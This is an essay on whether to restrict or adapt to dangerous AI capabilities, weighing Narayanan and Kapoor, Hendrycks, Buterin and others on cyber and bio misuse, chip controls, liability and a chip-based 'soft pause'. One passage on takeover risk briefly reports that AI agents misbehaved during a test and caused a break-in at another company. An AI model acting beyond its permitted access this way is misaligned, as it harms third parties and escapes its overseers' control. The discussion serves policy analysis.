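The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would start with defences against misuse. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a model can't reliably refuse to help with misuse because it rarely has the context to identify it. Spam filters and secure browsers don't depend on information about anyone's intentions, and they already work against human scammers.

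They also think restriction creates new dangers. If only a few companies may build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on each model, and a single flaw could affect them all, much as worms spread through computers running Windows in the 2000s. Outside researchers would also lose the access they need to study the models. And a society that relies on restriction is badly exposed if somebody leaks the weights.

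They recommend starting with "no regret" policies, which should help whether AI turns out to be ordinary or extraordinary. These include early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also favour open models, but more cautiously, because they accept that wide access could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI justifies extraordinary government action. They judge how extraordinary a measure is by how far it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who aren't responsible for those harms, or bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. They argue that more extraordinary measures need stronger justification. The June order that took Fable 5 offline arguably had all three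 features. A law requiring DNA companies to screen orders would have the first two, yet Narayanan and Kapoor support better screening, so a measure can have some of these features and still be justified under their test.

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes speeding up inventions that protect people and don't concentrate power, such as air filters, secure software and vaccines that any hospital could make from published instructions. He argues that free societies do best when defence is easy, because when attack is easy people need a protector, and the protector can become permanent. He also doubts that the people in charge are always safer than everyone else, since governments funded some of the research on dangerous viruses that he thinks may have caused Covid.

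Buterin rejects general attempts to slow technology down, because delay does a lot of harm and whoever secretly ignores a slowdown gets ahead. But if powerful AI might be only five years away, he would first make people legally liable for the harm it does. If that weren't enough, he would support a worldwide "soft pause" that cut available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years.

### Speed, attack and enforcement

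Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. In the 2026 essay they acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for this. But slow adoption could be a reason to worry more about misuse, because defenders do have to wait. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI for diagnosis may also take years to adopt it for security. Project Glasswing's results fit this worry, since the model found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them.

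The two sides are partly talking about different software when they disagree about whether attack outruns defence. Narayanan and Kapoor say that tools for finding flaws have usually helped defenders, who know their own systems and can search them first. Fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual inputs to make it fail, have long found flaws at a scale no person could match. They are free to download, and defenders use them routinely. Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that go unpatched for years, and they agree that frequently updated software such as Chrome is more resilient.

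The 2026 evidence supports Hendrycks and colleagues on old infrastructure but is mixed on modern software such as Firefox, which researchers kept breaking into even after Mozilla's repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more cautious. They now say AI might temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders, as the first internet worms did, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

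In biology, how much restriction should remain depends on which step of an attack an analyst considers. Cures will probably keep lagging behind new pathogens, as Hendrycks and colleagues say. But Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop attackers earlier, while they are still obtaining materials and equipment. The two arguments are compatible, because a country could be good at keeping DNA from attackers but bad at curing the diseases they create.

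The largest factual dispute is whether anyone can enforce a restriction. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on chips, physical objects that inspectors can count. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. But as Kimi K2.5 showed, a later model can reach the same score with far less computing power, so the correlation doesn't show that chip controls can keep a fixed capability out of reach.

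AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives further reasons for doubt. A country needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build a nuclear bomb, and even one crude bomb changes its position in the world, but it can build a useful AI model with slightly worse chips. A few firms dominate chip production today, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced chips to China, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up. In that case, export controls give the country that imposes them some time, which its government has to decide how to use.

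Since the strongest open-weight models mostly come from China, any durable restriction on them would need China's agreement. Chan proposes that the United States and China adopt common safeguards against cyber, chemical and biological misuse, so that criminals can't turn to models from whichever country has weaker safeguards. He also suggests sharing information about people who try to misuse AI, and an emergency line for attacks disguised as the other country's work. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan, thinks cooperation is feasible if it starts small and focuses on specific dangers. These measures would help most with models that companies run as a service. Open-weight models would need a further agreement on what developers may release.

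### Liberty and rare disasters

Better forecasts wouldn't fully settle how much restriction should remain. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to build a model limits freedom in a way that paying for defences doesn't, so they want a stronger justification for the licence, even if both policies would prevent the same amount of harm.

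A 2026 essay gives examples of excessive restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US bill would have criminalised sharing bomb-making instructions online. The eventual law covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back most of those rules, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. These cases show how a restriction can block benefits that its supporters didn't foresee. However, the feared disasters never came in these cases, while Bostrom worries about a technology that would cause one.

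Bostrom argues that even people who are very suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a region. That is probably right, but people would still disagree about who has to prove the necessity, and how. Waiting for proof could mean waiting until the disaster happens, but a government that acts without proof could use the same argument to justify almost any power.

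A cost-benefit calculation may not help much, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a restriction costs legitimate users $20 billion a year and could prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion. The restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. An analyst who thinks it lowers the chance by one point will therefore find it well worth the cost, while one who thinks it lowers the chance by 0.01 points will find it far too expensive.

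Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either estimate would have a sound basis. There is no record of past AI catastrophes like the record of car crashes that insurers use, and forecasts of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever forecast is right. Someone less tolerant of rare disasters could instead respond to the same uncertainty by paying the $20 billion as insurance.

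### If the damage is permanent or attackers always win

If the first failure is final, nobody can learn from it, and compensation and recovery plans are useless. A restriction is then especially valuable while it lasts, but it won't last longer just because the harm would be severe.

Suppose that once a capability has spread, the chance of an irreversible disaster is 1% a year. Over 20 years, the total risk is 18.2%. A restriction that delays the spread by six months lowers it to 17.8%, while defences that halve the yearly risk throughout lower it to 9.5%. The delay would matter more if most of the danger came in the first few months, or if defenders used the time to build those defences.

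Defences might not work at all against some risks, and the usual example is takeover by an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that further research could still show the risk to be zero. They expect a system that behaves badly to fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with important ones. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during a test, before any release, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the test led to a break-in at another company, and a much more capable system could do lasting damage during testing.

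Attackers might also keep winning however much defenders spend. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American Cold War programme to intercept nuclear missiles, which never produced a reliable shield despite heavy investment. The comparison is fair for a pathogen that no drug can treat, but less convincing for the attack as a whole, because defenders can also keep attackers from obtaining the materials or slow the spread of the disease. In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, filtered air slows the virus, and the outbreak dies out without anyone needing a cure, even though only 60% of people wear masks and stay home when their test results indicate they should.

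If attack beat defence at every step, the measures that Hendrycks and colleagues propose wouldn't be enough either, because a few years of chip tracking would only postpone the damage. The choice would be to never develop the capability or to adopt something like Bostrom's surveillance, which would have to work everywhere for as long as the danger lasted. Anyone who uses this argument against adaptation should say which they support.

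### If progress is too fast

New dangers may also arrive faster than society can prepare for them. Suppose a dangerous capability appears every six months, and preparing for each takes a year. A country that prepares for them one at a time will be ready for three of the six that appear in three years. If backups and trained responders from the first effort cut each later one to six months, it will be ready for five. This is a good reason to start with measures that help against many dangers, but they won't be enough if a new danger appears every six weeks.

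Toner is pessimistic about such a world but still thinks preparation is a better use of effort than clamping down on access, which would also have to keep up with very fast progress. This compares two weak options and doesn't rule out slowing the development of the most advanced models.

Buterin's soft pause is meant for this situation. Large AI chips would contain a component that needs three signatures every week from international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If the bodies stopped signing, the chips would stop running. The same signatures would serve every chip, so nobody could exempt a favoured company. Consumer devices wouldn't be affected. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency.

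The pause needs preparation too. Manufacturers would have to build the component into new chips for several years before it covered most of the world's computing power, and the bodies would need to agree beforehand on what would justify a pause. A pause wouldn't stop a small group from running a dangerous model on consumer hardware. But for a danger from the largest systems, it would give defenders much longer than the few months open-weight models now take to catch up.

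### Adaptation as an excuse

In the 1990s, many people working on climate change avoided talking about adaptation because they feared it would give governments an excuse not to cut emissions. AI developers could use adaptation as a similar excuse, justifying a model's release by saying that society has had time to prepare, whether or not it has. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "hands-off" camp that opposes all restrictions and defends open releases by claiming that AI favours defenders. That camp could use a few encouraging facts about cyber defence to support its position.

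The best protection is to make a model's release depend on evidence collected by someone other than the developer. Otherwise, the developer can decide for itself when society has had enough time to adapt. For example, if a delay is supposed to last until 80% of water utilities can isolate an infected network, an outside body can test a sample of them. If they haven't reached 80%, a developer that still wants to release the model has to argue for it openly.

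Restriction can become an excuse not to prepare, too. An official who believes that a dangerous model is locked away has less reason to spend money on backups. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a country relies on nonproliferation, a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could cause instability, and the damage would be greater because nobody had prepared. Nobody has measured either effect well for AI. The climate parallel doesn't settle the matter, because governments eventually adopted policies both to adapt and to cut emissions, but still fell short on emissions for many reasons besides adaptation.

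### Who pays for the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience doesn't impose costs on AI companies. But unless governments arrange otherwise, taxpayers and the organisations at risk will have to pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest this is partly why governments find restrictions tempting. A restriction puts the burden on the companies that create the risk, and the executive branch can often impose one by itself. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government has found difficult.

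Liability can make developers consider other people's losses. Suppose releasing a model now instead of in six months earns its developer an extra $100 million and causes $300 million more in expected harm to others. If the developer has to pay for a quarter of the harm, it expects to lose $75 million and releases the model. If it has to pay for 40%, it expects to lose $120 million and waits. Hendrycks and colleagues want courts to presume that a developer is partly responsible when someone uses its model to cause serious harm. They prefer this to licensing because good safeguards change every year, and most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

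Liability works less well for the largest disasters. A company with $50 billion in assets can pay at most 5% of $1 trillion in damage, so it has little reason to worry about the other 95%. Victims also have to show what caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful development. Courts may be unable to hold an open-weight developer in another country liable.

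Buterin would prefer to put liability on users, since they decide what an AI system does, but he admits that they may be anonymous or unable to pay. The attacker in the OALABS case, for example, appeared to be a young man living in Ethiopia (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*), and his victims are unlikely to recover much from him. Buterin therefore considers liability for developers and for companies that offer AI as a service, which have more money and still influence how safe a model is.

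His most unusual proposal is to make the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI system uses it in a catastrophic attack. This would give every data centre and laboratory a strong reason to improve its security. Liability would be reasonable for a cloud company that left a known flaw open for months, but a rural hospital would have to pay for an attack it had neither the staff nor the money to prevent. The rule would work better if it exempted small organisations, or if they first received public help to meet a minimum standard.

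AI may harm poorer countries that haven't profited from it. Qi Haotian, in his reply to Chan, notes that many of them are especially exposed to AI-enabled cybercrime and misinformation but lack the capacity to respond. They can't easily tax or sue a developer in California or Beijing. Restrictions could also hurt them by making AI harder to get. Qi therefore wants the United States and China to provide technical help instead of just limiting access.

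A levy on developers would reach companies that a lawsuit might not, and it would raise money before the damage occurs. But a developer that made its model safer would still pay the same unless the levy depended on risk, which brings back the problem of measuring risk. Combining a modest levy with liability would at least fund some defences while preserving developers' incentive to be careful.

### How governments and developers moved in 2026

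The US government pursued restriction and adaptation at the same time. In June, while its order against Anthropic was still in force, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep the capabilities for such attacks from malicious people. He agrees, and calls the attempt "an unwinnable battle".

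Besides the order, Narayanan and Kapoor mention the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and rumours of licensing requirements for AI companies. They see these as signs that restrictions will keep growing unless supporters of restriction say where they would stop. On adaptation, they welcome a letter from members of Congress urging better coordination on cyber risks, but point out that it is only a letter. The November policy on DNA screening is a more substantial step, though it leaves out private buyers.

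In practice, developers mostly followed something like Toner's approach, giving defenders early access and releasing the models more widely later. But the length of each delay seems to have depended more on competition and on each company's own safeguards than on whether defenders were ready. By the time GLM-5.3 was available to everyone, open-source maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic had found.

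In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said policymakers should reject nonproliferation, but in 2026 they acknowledged that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time. This brought them closer to Hendrycks and colleagues, who had already accepted that restriction is temporary. Most sides now support a short delay to give defenders time, so the harder disagreements are about what to do when a few months aren't enough.

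### Choosing for one capability

How much to restrict a particular capability depends mainly on how soon it will spread, whether society could recover from the worst likely harm, how long the defences will take, and the value of the legitimate uses that a restriction would block. In the table, spread is fast if a comparable open-weight model is likely within a year, and defences are slow if they need more than a year. The last two columns give a suggested policy, depending on the value of the blocked uses.

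| Spread | Worst harm | Defences | Blocked uses have little value | Blocked uses have great value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Recoverable | Quick | Withhold until defenders are ready | Give defenders a short head start, then release |
| Fast | Recoverable | Slow | Delay while possible; arrange backups now | Delay briefly; spend the time on backups and isolation |
| Fast | Irreversible | Quick | Withhold until outsiders have tested the defences | Allow vetted users only until those tests succeed |
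| Fast | Irreversible | Slow | Leave it out of general models; ban open release; prepare for the ban to fail | Allow vetted users only; ban open release; consider slowing frontier development |
| Slow | Recoverable | Quick | Restrict until defences work, then stop | Build defences; punish misuse |
| Slow | Recoverable | Slow | Restrict for some years, with regular reviews | Refuse only the clearest misuse; start the defences |
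| Slow | Irreversible | Quick | Keep the restriction as a second layer | Restrict until defences pass outside tests |
| Slow | Irreversible | Slow | Restrict for as long as it works; start the defences now | Restrict with vetted and emergency access; start the defences now |

Finding flaws in a browser that updates itself belongs in the first row, on the right. Attacks on old control systems mostly belong in the second row, unless an analyst thinks a long blackout could do permanent damage. Detailed help with dangerous pathogens has few legitimate users, and defences against its misuse take a long time to put in place, but nobody has measured how quickly open-weight models are catching up there. If they are a few months behind, it belongs in the fourth row, and the priority is whatever can be ready before the ban fails. If they are several years behind, it belongs in the last row, and there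 is time to build some of the defences that could replace the restriction.
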